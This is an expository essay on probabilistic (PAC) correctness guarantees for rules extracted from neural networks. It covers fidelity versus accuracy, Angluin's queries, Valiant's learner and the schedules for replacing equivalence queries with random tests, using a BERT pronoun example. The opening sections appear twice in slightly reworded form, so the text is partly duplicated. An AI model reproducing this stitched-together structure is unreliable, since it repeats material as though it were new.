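# Probabilistic correctness guarantees for rules extracted from neural networks

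## What it means for extracted rules to match a network

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network's behaviour in a form people can read, such as if-then rules or a decision tree. The field dates from the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on it. A smaller line of work gives the rules a probabilistic guarantee, which bounds how often they disagree with the network.

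BERT is a family of language models trained to fill in missing words. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extracted rules for when a BERT model chooses "she" or "he" to complete sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". They combined five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations, giving 5 · 9 · 8 = 360 possible sentences. One rule they extracted was "nurse → female", which means that the model fills in "she" if the occupation is nurse.

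A reader deciding whether this rule describes the model might ask how many of the 360 sentences anyone tried, whether the rule has exceptions, and what the model does with the other seven occupations.

### Target, hypothesis and queries

Let X be the set of inputs under study, here the 360 sentences. Let f be the function on X that is 1 where the network ranks "she" above "he" and 0 where it ranks "he" above "she". The extracted rules are meant to match f, which covers only a small part of the network's behavior because the network can also complete sentences outside X.

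Extracted rules can match a network without reflecting its internals. The methods at issue here are what El Mekkaoui and colleagues call "pedagogical", meaning that they treat the network as a black box and relate its outputs to its inputs. "Decompositional" methods instead derive rules from individual units inside the network. Ozaki (2024) points out in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* that a tree extracted with a pedagogical method can inform people about a model's overall behaviour, but does not explain how the model works inside.

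A hypothesis h is the learner's current proposal for f. "Nurse → she" becomes a hypothesis only once it also covers the other occupations, as in "Nurse → she, everyone else → he". The hypothesis class H contains every hypothesis that the learner may propose, and |H| is its size. For example, H might contain only conjunctions of yes/no features, such as "dancer and not born before 1875". Each of n features can appear plainly, appear negated or be left out, so there are 3^n conjunctions (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). The pronoun sentences use 22 features (5 + 9 + 8), which gives about 31 billion conjunctions. These are a tiny fraction of the 2^4,194,304 possible yes/no functions on 22 such features, so choosing this class makes a strong assumption about what the target looks like.

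The learner gathers evidence through queries, in a framework that the computer scientist Dana Angluin set out in the 1980s. In a membership query, the learner submits an input x and receives f(x). In an equivalence query, it submits a hypothesis h and receives either confirmation that h equals f on every input or a counterexample, an input on which the two disagree.

Suppose the network fills in "she" in all 45 sentences about nurses and in the nine sentences about dancers born after 1970, and "he" everywhere else. Each of those nine dancer sentences is then a counterexample to the nurse hypothesis. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) lets the teacher choose any of them and requires the learning method to succeed whichever one the teacher chooses.

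### Fidelity, and why it is not accuracy

The nurse hypothesis is wrong on nine sentences. How bad that is depends on how often those sentences turn up. The sampling distribution D gives every input a probability, and the error of h is the probability that an input drawn from D separates the hypothesis from the network:

error(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Fidelity is one minus error, and a fidelity figure means little unless the distribution D is known. If D makes all 360 sentences equally likely, the nurse hypothesis has error 9/360 = 0.025 and fidelity 97.5%. If half of the sentences drawn from D concern dancers born after 1970, the error is at least 0.5, although neither the rule nor the network has changed.

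Fidelity can also make a poor rule look good. The hypothesis "always he" errs on 54 of the 360 sentences, so its fidelity is 85% under the uniform distribution, but it identifies none of the cases of interest. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, credits Moradi and Samwald with one remedy for lopsided data, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class. "Always he" then scores 100% on the "he" sentences and zero on the "she" sentences.

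Many papers use "fidelity" in a weaker sense, to mean the share of a finite set of test inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Full functional equivalence is the strongest standard and requires agreement on every input in the domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that there are alternatives between the two. The guarantees discussed here are one such alternative, since they use a finite sample to support a claim about the whole distribution.

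Accuracy measures how well the rules match the truth, whereas fidelity measures how well they match the network. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a rule that matches the network but not the truth. The researchers took the entry of a man born in Germany in 1905 and listed as a nurse from Wikidata, a public database, and put his details into the template. The language model gave "She" a probability of 0.79 and "He" 0.07. On this input, the rule "nurse → she" describes the model correctly but gets the man's gender wrong. Correcting the rule to fit the man would reduce its fidelity to the model.

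Zhou (2004) argued in *Rule Extraction* that fidelity and accuracy conflict on any input the network gets wrong. Rules that copy the network there lose accuracy, and rules that give the true answer lose fidelity. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules generalized better than the network, and Zhou pointed out that pushing such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. On this view, the field had conflated two goals. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier is extracting rules *using* a network and should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand a network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore accuracy.

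Probabilistic guarantees of fidelity belong to the second project. That project is almost the only option for the pronoun sentences, since most of the 360 describe no particular person and have no correct pronoun. Where a correct answer exists, the two measures constrain each other, because rules can be wrong about the world only where the network is wrong or where the rules and the network disagree. If the network errs with probability at most η under D, and the rules disagree with it with probability at most ε, the rules err with probability at most η + ε.

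### Two goals for a learner

Exact learning requires a hypothesis that never disagrees with the target. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires only that the error be small with high probability. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2021) defines both formally. In the notation used here, they compare as follows.

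| | Exact learning | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's output h must satisfy | h(x) = f(x) for every x in X | Pr[error(h, f) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Source of information | Membership and equivalence queries | Inputs drawn at random from D, with their labels; in some versions membership queries as well |
| The promise holds for | Every target in H and every choice of counterexamples | Every target in H, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1 |

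The accuracy parameter ε bounds the probability that the rules and the network disagree on an input drawn from D. The outer probability in the PAC condition is taken over the random draw of the learner's examples, and the confidence parameter δ bounds the chance that this draw is so unrepresentative that the learner produces rules whose probability of disagreement exceeds ε.

In the running example, an analyst draws 50 sentences uniformly at random, with repetition allowed, and accepts the nurse hypothesis if no counterexample appears. Each draw misses the nine dancer sentences with probability 0.975, so all 50 miss them with probability 0.975^50, or about 0.28. An analyst who wanted an error of at most 0.01 would therefore accept this hypothesis, whose error is 0.025, about 28 times in 100. With 100 draws, this would happen about 8 times in 100. These probabilities come only from the random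 choice of sentences, since the hypothesis and its error are fixed.

δ = 0.05 means there is at most a 5% chance of drawing a sample that leads to rules with error above ε. It does not mean that the rules fail on 5% of inputs, or that each prediction has a 95% chance of being right. Once the analyst has drawn the sample and fixed the rules, their error is a definite number, either within ε or above it, and the analyst does not know which.

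Servedio explains why the definition needs both parameters. Without ε, the learner might have to see every possible input to rule out very rare "corner cases", and without δ, it would have to succeed even after an extremely unlucky draw of examples.

The PAC definition requires success for every distribution D, but it measures error under the same D that supplied the examples. Servedio illustrates this limit with an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. In the textbook setting, D comes from nature and the learner does not know it. An analyst who queries a network usually generates the inputs and so chooses D. The guarantee then covers only inputs drawn from the distribution the analyst chose.

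### Three forms of rules, and whether any of them fits

The literature on guarantees works mostly with three kinds of hypothesis. One is the Horn rule, an if-then rule whose conditions are joined by "and" and which has at most one conclusion. In the Horn rule "nurse ∧ male → ⊥", ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the rule excludes the combination. Blum and colleagues made gender an input feature and tested whether the model's pronoun agreed with it, so the rule means that the pronoun never agrees for male nurses. A rule with a choice in its conclusion, such as "if a then b or c", is not Horn.

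A decision tree asks one question at a time: "Nurse? If yes, 'she'; if no, 'he'."

A finite automaton reads a string symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed number of states. If it has two states, switches between them at every "a", and accepts a string only when it finishes in the state it started in, it accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's.

Any of these can match a network exactly only if the class H contains a match. Realizability is the assumption that some h in H equals f. In the running example, a tree with three questions (nurse? dancer? born after 1970?) reproduces the target exactly. Under the uniform distribution, the best tree with a single question asks about nurses and has an error of 0.025, which no amount of data will bring down to 0.01.

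Allowing large enough trees always achieves realizability on a finite set of inputs, because a tree can match any function by using a separate leaf for each input if necessary. But a tree with 360 leaves is no easier to read than a table of 360 answers. A small class is better for readability and a large one for realizability, and I know of no setting in which that tension goes away.

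## What it means for extracted rules to match a network

Rule extraction expresses the behaviour of a trained neural network in a form people can read, such as if-then rules or a decision tree. The field dates from the late 1980s, and El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado reviewed 89 papers on it in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). A smaller line of work adds a probabilistic guarantee that bounds how often the rules disagree with the network.

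*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) describes rules extracted from BERT models, a family of language models trained to fill in missing words. A model receives a sentence such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and has to fill the blank with "she" or "he". The sentences combine five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations, which makes 5 · 9 · 8 = 360 possible sentences. One of the extracted rules was "nurse → female", which means that the model fills in "she" if the occupation is nurse.

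To judge whether this rule describes the model, a reader might ask how many of the 360 sentences anyone tried, whether the rule has exceptions, and what the model does with the other seven occupations.

### Target, hypothesis and queries

Let X be the set of inputs under study, here the 360 sentences. Let f be the function the network computes on X, equal to 1 where the network prefers "she" and 0 where it prefers "he". The target is f, which captures only a small part of the network's behavior, since the network can also complete sentences outside X.

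The target also leaves out the network's internals. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods "pedagogical" if they treat the network as a black box and relate its outputs to its inputs, and "decompositional" if they derive rules from individual units inside it. Extraction by queries is pedagogical. Ozaki (2024), in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, concludes that a tree extracted this way can inform people about a model's overall behaviour but does not explain how the model works inside.

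A hypothesis h is the learner's current proposal for f. "Nurse → she, everyone else → he" is a hypothesis, but "nurse → she" alone is not, because it leaves the other occupations open. The hypothesis class H contains every hypothesis that the learner may propose, and |H| is its size. Suppose the learner may propose only conjunctions of yes/no features, such as "dancer and not born before 1875". Each of n features can appear plainly, appear negated or be left out, so there are 3^n conjunctions (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). The pronoun sentences use 22 features (5 + 9 + 8), which gives about 31 billion conjunctions. There are far more yes/no functions on 22 such features, 2 to the power 4,194,304, so choosing a class like this one assumes a lot about the target.

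The learner gathers evidence through queries, in a framework that the computer scientist Dana Angluin set out in the 1980s. In a membership query, the learner picks an input x and asks for f(x). In an equivalence query, it submits a hypothesis h and asks whether h equals f on every input. If the answer is no, the learner also receives a counterexample, an input on which h and f disagree.

Suppose the network fills in "she" in all 45 sentences about nurses and in the nine sentences about dancers born after 1970, and "he" everywhere else. Each of those nine dancer sentences is a counterexample to the nurse hypothesis. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) lets the teacher choose which counterexample to give and requires the learning method to succeed whichever one the teacher chooses.

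### Fidelity, and why it is not accuracy

The nurse hypothesis is wrong on nine sentences. How bad that is depends on how often those sentences turn up. The sampling distribution D gives every input a probability, and the error of h is the probability that hypothesis and network disagree on an input drawn from D:

error(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Fidelity is one minus error. If D makes all 360 sentences equally likely, the nurse hypothesis has error 9/360 = 0.025 and fidelity 97.5%. If D puts half its weight on dancers born after 1970, the error is 0.5, although neither the rule nor the network has changed. So a fidelity figure means little without the distribution used to calculate it.

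Fidelity can also make a rule look better than it is. The hypothesis "always he" is wrong on 54 of the 360 sentences, so its fidelity is 85% under the uniform distribution, even though it misses every case of interest. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, lists computing fidelity separately for each class as one remedy for imbalanced data. "Always he" then scores 100% on the "he" sentences and zero on the "she" sentences.

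Many papers use "fidelity" to mean the share of a finite set of test inputs on which the rules and the network agree. This is weaker than full functional equivalence, which requires agreement on every input in the domain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that various alternatives lie between the two. A probabilistic guarantee is one of them, since it uses a finite sample to support a claim about the whole distribution.

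Accuracy measures how well the rules match the truth, while fidelity measures how well they match the network. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, give an example where the two differ. From Wikidata, a public database, they took the entry of a man born in Germany in 1905 and listed as a nurse, and put his details into the template. The language model gave "She" a probability of 0.79 and "He" 0.07. The rule "nurse → she" therefore matches the model on this input, even though it is false for the man. Changing the rule to fit him would lower its fidelity.

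*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) argues that fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever a network errs, because rules can't both match the network and give the true answer there. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules generalized better than the network itself, and Zhou pointed out that pushing such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. In Zhou's view, the field had conflated two goals. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier is extracting rules *using* a network and should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand a network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore accuracy.

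Guarantees of fidelity belong to the second project, which is almost the only one possible for the pronoun sentences, because a filled-in template need not describe a particular person, and when it doesn't, no pronoun is correct. When a correct answer does exist, fidelity and accuracy constrain each other. The rules can be wrong only where the network is wrong or where they disagree with it, so if the network errs with probability at most η under D, and the rules disagree with it with probability at most ε, the rules err with probability at most η + ε.

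### Two goals for a learner

Exact learning requires a hypothesis that never disagrees with the target. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires only that the error be small with high probability. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2021) defines both formally. They compare as follows in the notation used here.

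| | Exact learning | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's output h must satisfy | h(x) = f(x) for every x in X | Pr[error(h, f) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Source of information | Membership and equivalence queries | Inputs drawn at random from D, with their labels; in some versions membership queries as well |
| The promise holds for | Every target in H and every choice of counterexamples | Every target in H, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1 |

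The accuracy parameter ε caps the probability that the rules and the network disagree on an input drawn from D. The outer probability in the PAC condition is over the random draw of the learner's examples, and the confidence parameter δ caps the chance that an unrepresentative draw leads the learner to a hypothesis with error greater than ε.

In the running example, an analyst draws 50 sentences uniformly at random, with repetition allowed, and accepts the nurse hypothesis if no counterexample appears. Each draw misses the nine dancer sentences with probability 0.975, so all 50 miss them with probability 0.975^50, or about 0.28. An analyst who wanted an error of at most 0.01 would therefore accept a hypothesis whose error is 0.025 about 28 times in 100. With 100 draws, this falls to about 8 times in 100. Because the hypothesis and its error are fixed, whether the analyst accepts it depends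 only on which sentences are drawn.

Once the analyst has drawn the sample and fixed the rules, the rules' error is a definite number, either at most ε or above it, and the analyst does not know which. Setting δ = 0.05 does not mean that the rules fail on 5% of inputs or that each prediction has a 95% chance of being right.

Servedio explains that the definition needs ε because the learner might otherwise have to see every possible input to rule out very rare "corner cases", and needs δ so that the learner doesn't have to succeed even after an extremely unlucky draw of examples.

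The PAC definition requires a learner to succeed for every distribution D, but it measures error under the same D that supplied the examples. Servedio compares a change of distribution to an animal learning in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finding itself in a rain forest. In the textbook setting, the learner neither chooses nor knows D. An analyst who queries a network usually generates the inputs and therefore chooses D, and the guarantee applies only to the distribution chosen.

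### Three forms of rules, and whether any of them fits

Three kinds of hypothesis recur in this literature. One is the Horn rule, an if-then rule that joins its conditions with "and" and has at most one conclusion. For example, "nurse ∧ male → ⊥" excludes the combination of nurse and male, because ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Blum and colleagues made gender one of the input features and asked whether the model's pronoun agreed with it, so this rule means that the model's pronoun never agrees with the gender of a male nurse. A rule with "or" in its conclusion, such as "if a then b or c", is not Horn.

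A decision tree asks one question at a time: "Nurse? If yes, 'she'; if no, 'he'."

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, suppose an automaton has two states, switches between them only when it reads an "a", and accepts a string if it ends in the starting state. This automaton accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's.

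A learner can match a network f exactly only if its hypothesis class H contains some h equal to f. The assumption that it does is called realizability. In the running example, a tree with three questions (nurse? dancer? born after 1970?) reproduces the target exactly. Under the uniform distribution, the best tree with a single question asks about nurses and has an error of 0.025, so no amount of data will bring the error of a single-question tree down to 0.01.

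Allowing large enough trees always guarantees realizability, because every function on a finite set of inputs has a tree that matches it, if need be with a separate leaf for each input. But a tree with 360 leaves is no easier to read than a table of 360 answers, so readability favors a smaller class of trees.

The assumption that some set of rules matches the network exactly usually fails for Horn rules. If two inputs satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the input that has only the features they share. So no set of Horn rules can reproduce a network that accepts an input with only feature a and an input with only feature b, but rejects the input with neither. Blum and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a trained network is exactly Horn, and they show that the classical algorithm for learning Horn rules may never stop when the network isn't.

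Finite automata have the same problem, since none can recognize brackets nested to unlimited depth, which requires unlimited counting. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) therefore extracts tree automata, which read nested structures, from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An earlier method had counted every string with mismatched brackets as rejected, without running the network on it. For a transformer trained on brackets, this produced an automaton with two states. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the network on the mismatched strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states. The grammars derived from the two automata agreed on all the well-formed inputs in a random sample, so the small automaton was a fair description of the network on those inputs, but it didn't show how the network handles mismatched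 ones.

### The query a network cannot answer

A membership query takes one run of the network. An equivalence query concerns all inputs at once, and a network has no operation that answers it, since it maps one input to one output. Ozaki compares the learner to a doctor and the teacher to a patient. The patient can say whether they had a fever, but it would make no sense to ask them to confirm the diagnosis or give a counterexample.

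An analyst could test all 360 sentences, but exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If n yes/no features combine freely, there are 2^n inputs to compare: about 4.2 million for n = 22, over a billion for n = 30, and about 10^30 for n = 100. At a million inputs per second, the last case would take some 40 million billion years. Testing only some of the inputs leaves uncertainty, because two networks can agree on every input tested and differ on the next. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) similarly notes that finitely many membership answers do not, in general, identify a whole formal language.

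Checking whether two networks compute the same function can be hard even with access to their weights. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) examines this problem for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. An efficient algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer, but with two or more the problem is coNP-complete, so an efficient algorithm would imply P = NP. A single input on which the networks differ proves that they are not equivalent, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every pair that is equivalent. The proof of coNP-completeness encodes a logical formula in a network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. Even confirming that a network's output is always zero is therefore hard in the worst case.

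Angluin already doubted in 1988 that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and offered random testing as a practical substitute.

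## 1984–1988: random tests replace the equivalence query

Random tests can miss a rare disagreement, so a learner that relies on them cannot guarantee an exact match and needs a weaker standard of success. Valiant published one in 1984, four years before Angluin proposed replacing the equivalence query with random tests.

### Valiant's learner

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes of concepts a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps without being explicitly programmed with them. Valiant's learner can call two routines. EXAMPLES returns a random positive example, an input on which the target equals 1, from a distribution unknown to the learner. ORACLE takes an input of the learner's choice and returns the target's value there, much like a membership query. If the input leaves some features open, ORACLE returns 1 only if the target is 1 for every way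 of filling them in.

With probability at least 1 − ε, the learner must output a formula that never gives 1 where the target gives 0 and that misses at most a fraction ε of the positive examples, weighted by their probability. Its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, the number of features and the size of the target. Valiant used one parameter for both the failure probability and the error, remarked that two would be more precise, and mentioned errors in both directions as a possible extension. By 1988 Angluin was stating the definition with separate ε and δ, two-sided error and a single distribution D over all inputs.

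Monotone DNF, one of the classes that Valiant proved learnable, consists of formulas that join conjunctions with "or" and contain no negations. The network in the running example computes such a formula on the 360 sentences. It outputs "she" if the person is a nurse, or a dancer born after 1970. Valiant's algorithm starts from the formula that is always 0, which here means "always he". Suppose EXAMPLES returns a dancer born after 1970 in Africa. The formula gets this sentence wrong, so the learner tries to drop its features one at a time. It first asks whether every dancer born after 1970 gets "she", regardless of location. The answer is yes, so it drops the location. Dropping the birth period fails because dancers born earlier get "he", and so does dropping the occupation. The learner therefore adds "dancer and born after 1970" to the formula. It finds the other conjunction in the same way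 when it receives an example about a nurse.

To bound the number of random examples needed, Valiant compares the problem to drawing marbles from an urn that holds S types in unknown proportions. As long as the types not yet seen make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new one. With probability above 99%, the types missing from a sample of 200(S + ln 100) marbles therefore make up less than 1% of the urn in total. Each correction to the formula corresponds to drawing a new type, so if the formula can need at most S corrections, (2/ε)(S + ln(1/ε)) examples are enough. For the two conjunctions above, this comes to 200 examples at ε = 0.05.

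The argument depends on the error never increasing. Each new conjunction covers more positive examples and introduces no mistakes, so once the formula is good enough it stays good enough, and the learner can output its final formula. If a learner instead rebuilds its hypothesis after each counterexample, its error can increase, because correcting one input may break others.

Valiant expected some classes to be unlearnable. If a cipher withstands attackers who choose the messages to encrypt, no efficient learner can reproduce its encryption function from queries, even though the function is easy to compute.

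### Angluin's queries

Angluin came to the subject from interactive programs such as Ehud Shapiro's debugger for the programming language Prolog, which asked the programmer whether particular statements were true and used the answers to find the faulty part of the program. She classified the possible kinds of question in a 1986 Yale report. Her 1987 algorithm, now known as L*, uses membership and equivalence queries to identify any finite automaton exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

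Neither kind of query is enough by itself. To find the single n-bit string that an automaton accepts, a learner with only membership queries may have to try nearly all 2^n possibilities. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that equivalence queries alone cannot identify automata in polynomial time.

The 1988 paper connects the two lines of work in both directions. To learn monotone DNF exactly, Angluin replaced the random examples in Valiant's algorithm with equivalence queries. The resulting algorithm needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries for a formula with m conjunctions over n features. Angluin also showed how to replace equivalence queries with random examples in any exact learner. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) traces this second conversion to the 1987 paper as well. Angluin credits the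 idea of testing a hypothesis at random to a grammar-identification method that Knobe and Knobe published in 1976.

### The conversion, step by step

The analyst fixes ε, δ and D, then runs the exact learner unchanged until it makes an equivalence query. Let hᵢ be the hypothesis in the i-th such query.

1. Draw qᵢ inputs independently from D, where qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.
2. Compare hᵢ with the target on each of them.
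3. If they disagree on some input, return it to the learner as a counterexample. The test can stop at the first one.
4. If they agree on all qᵢ inputs, answer "yes". The learner halts and outputs hᵢ.

*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) describes random testing as a weaker check than the equivalence query, because it assesses only whether counterexamples are rare under D, not whether any exist.

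With D uniform over the 360 sentences and ε = δ = 0.05, the monotone DNF learner starts with the hypothesis "always he", which has an error of 0.15. Test 1 draws up to 74 sentences, but on average a "she" sentence turns up by about the seventh. Five out of six "she" sentences concern nurses. If this one does, the learner reduces it to "nurse" and proposes the nurse hypothesis. Test 2 draws up to 88 sentences, and all 88 miss the nine dancer sentences with probability 0.975^88, or about 0.11. If that happens, the learner stops with an error of 0.025, which is within the permitted 0.05. Otherwise it adds the conjunction about dancers and passes test 3, with 102 draws, because its hypothesis now equals the target.

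The three tests use at most 264 draws, not many fewer than the 360 needed to check every sentence. But qᵢ does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so a network with a billion of them would need no more draws if the learner still asked three equivalence queries.

### Why the guarantee holds

The claim is that the learner outputs a hypothesis with error above ε with probability at most δ.

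Consider the moment when the learner has proposed hᵢ and nobody has yet drawn the inputs for test i. Whatever happened earlier, hᵢ is now a fixed function. Suppose its error is above ε. Then a random input from D fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − ε, and since the draws are independent,

Pr[hᵢ passes test i] ≤ (1 − ε)^qᵢ ≤ e^(−ε·qᵢ) ≤ e^(−ln(1/δ) − i ln 2) = δ/2^i.

The second inequality holds because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) for every x, and the third follows from the choice of qᵢ.

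The learner can output a bad hypothesis only if a bad hypothesis passes test 1, or test 2, or some later test. The probability that at least one of these events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … ≤ δ.

This step does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because the outcome of one test affects the next hypothesis. If the learner makes random choices, the probability is taken over those choices too, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) states explicitly.

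The learner also halts. Every "no" comes with a genuine counterexample, so until the first "yes" the learner is in the same position as if a truthful teacher had chosen those counterexamples. Angluin requires an exact learner to succeed whichever counterexamples the teacher chooses, including these. If the learner needs at most K equivalence queries with any truthful teacher, it therefore needs at most K here. Either an earlier hypothesis passes its tests, or the learner reaches the target, which passes every test.

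The tests have to get longer because each one is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass. Suppose an analyst with ε = δ = 0.05 used 60 inputs every time, which is enough for a single test. A hypothesis with an error just above 0.05 would pass with probability about 0.046. If the learner proposed 50 such hypotheses in a row, the chance that at least one passed would be about 90%.

### Where the size of the hypothesis class went

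|H| appears nowhere in the schedule or the proof. This is surprising at first, because a learner with more hypotheses to choose from has more ways to find one that fits the data by luck.

The usual way to bound the chance that a bad hypothesis fits the examples by luck is to count the hypotheses. Suppose a learner draws m examples and then picks any hypothesis in H that fits them all. Because the choice depends on the examples, the bound has to cover every bad hypothesis in H, meaning every one with error above ε. Each fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that at least one does is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. To bring this below δ, (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough. For the 3^22 conjunctions over the pronoun features, with ε = δ = 0.05, that is 544 examples.

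Angluin's test reverses the order, so the learner commits to one hypothesis before the test inputs are drawn. The choice of hypothesis therefore can't depend on those inputs, and the guarantee needs no allowance for the other members of H. Ozaki's informal proof sketch says that a large enough sample supports "any hypothesis consistent with the sample". The conversion from equivalence queries to random tests doesn't need this stronger statement, which requires accounting for |H|.

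A rich class may still take more equivalence queries to search. For finite classes, Angluin describes a strategy in which the learner proposes the majority vote of all hypotheses that no counterexample has yet ruled out. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so log₂|H| queries are enough, or 34 for the conjunctions. The strategy is hard to use for rule extraction because a majority vote over billions of conjunctions is usually not a conjunction, and nobody could read it.

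### What repeated tests cost

Suppose the learner may ask up to 50 equivalence queries, again with ε = δ = 0.05. Test 1 needs 74 examples, and each later test needs about 14 more than the one before, so test 50 needs 754. If all 50 tests run to their full length, the total is about 20,700. In general, K tests cost about

(1/ε)(K ln(1/δ) + (K(K + 1)/2) ln 2)

examples, which grows with the square of K. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adds up the same schedule for Moore machines, which are automata that output a symbol in each state. There, K is the number of states plus the number of distinct outputs minus one, so a machine with 48 states and three outputs gives K = 50.

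These totals are upper bounds, because a test can stop at its first counterexample. Finding one takes about 1/e draws on average for a hypothesis with error e, so only hypotheses that are already nearly right need long tests.

The schedule requires so many examples largely because of how it divides up δ. It gives half of the permitted risk to test 1 and a quarter to test 2, which leaves test 50 with δ/2^50, an extremely strict standard. If the analyst knows in advance that there will be at most 50 tests, each can have an equal share, δ/50. Each test then needs (1/ε) ln(50/δ) examples, which rounds up to 139, so 50 tests need 6,950.

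Often the analyst does not know the limit. For the Horn-rule learner in *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017), the number of counterexamples has a polynomial bound, but the bound depends on the size of the unknown rule set. Any division of δ works as long as the shares add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are. Giving test i the share δ/(i(i + 1)) does this, because 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), and so the shares add up to δ(1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + …) = δ. Test i then needs

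(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln(i(i + 1)))

examples, rounded up, which grows with the logarithm of i.

| Risk allowed in test i | Test 1 of 50 | Test 50 of 50 | Total for 50 tests | Total for 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ/2^i (Angluin) | 74 | 754 | about 20,700 | about 7 million |
| δ/(i(i + 1)) | 74 | 217 | about 9,000 | about 297,000 |
| δ/K, with the limit K known | 139 | 139 | 6,950 | 199,000 |

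The logarithmic schedule requires slightly more examples than Angluin's in tests 2 to 4 (96 against 88 in test 2) and fewer from test 5 on, so it needs fewer in total over any long run. da Silva and Yovine still used Angluin's schedule in 2026 for their transformers. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) uses a slightly larger version of Angluin's, with i in place of i ln 2, which takes about 28,500 examples over 50 tests and lowers the total risk to 0.58δ.

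Where it applies, Valiant's one-pass method needs fewer examples than any of these. With at most 50 corrections and both probabilities set to 0.05, its bound is 40(50 + ln 20), or about 2,120 examples. Separate tests require more, but they don't depend on the error falling steadily.

Tightening ε requires many more additional examples than tightening δ. Dividing ε by ten makes every test ten times as large, while dividing δ by ten adds 2.3/ε examples to each test, which is 46 at ε = 0.05.

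### The general theorem and its conditions

The conversion treats the exact learner as a black box, so it applies to any exact learner. Any class that can be learned exactly in polynomial time with membership and equivalence queries can therefore be PAC learned in polynomial time with membership queries and random examples, though the converse is false. If the exact learner uses only equivalence queries, the PAC learner needs only random examples.

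Ozaki states this formally with a *learning framework*: a set of examples, a set of hypotheses, and a function that assigns to each hypothesis the examples it counts as positive. The target is one of the hypotheses. A framework is exactly learnable in polynomial time if a single learner identifies every target in it and the number of steps stays below a polynomial in the size of the target and the size of the largest counterexample so far. For PAC learning, the polynomial may also involve 1/ε and 1/δ, and the size of the largest example the learner receives at any point replaces that of the largest counterexample. Ozaki writes the theorem as ELP(MQ, EQ) ⊆ PLP(MQ, SQ), where EL and PL stand for exact and PAC learning, the final P for polynomial time, and MQ, EQ and SQ for membership, equivalence and sample queries.

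The time bound follows from the schedule. A learner that takes p steps asks at most p equivalence queries, so the tests require at most about (1/ε)(p ln(1/δ) + p² ln 2) examples, which is polynomial if p is. The learner must also evaluate its hypothesis on each example in polynomial time. Angluin's 1990 statement of the theorem requires a "reasonable representation system", which presumably excludes representations that are too slow to evaluate.

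The words "so far" in the exact definition close a loophole in Angluin's 1987 version. Without them, a learner could spend exponential time constructing a hypothesis whose counterexamples are all exponentially long, and its running time would still count as polynomial in the length of the counterexample it received. PAC learning doesn't need these words because the examples come from D, so the learner cannot force them to be long.

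The draws must also be independent and come from the same distribution D that defines the error, and their labels must be correct. A deterministic network meets the labeling condition automatically, because the target is whatever the network outputs.

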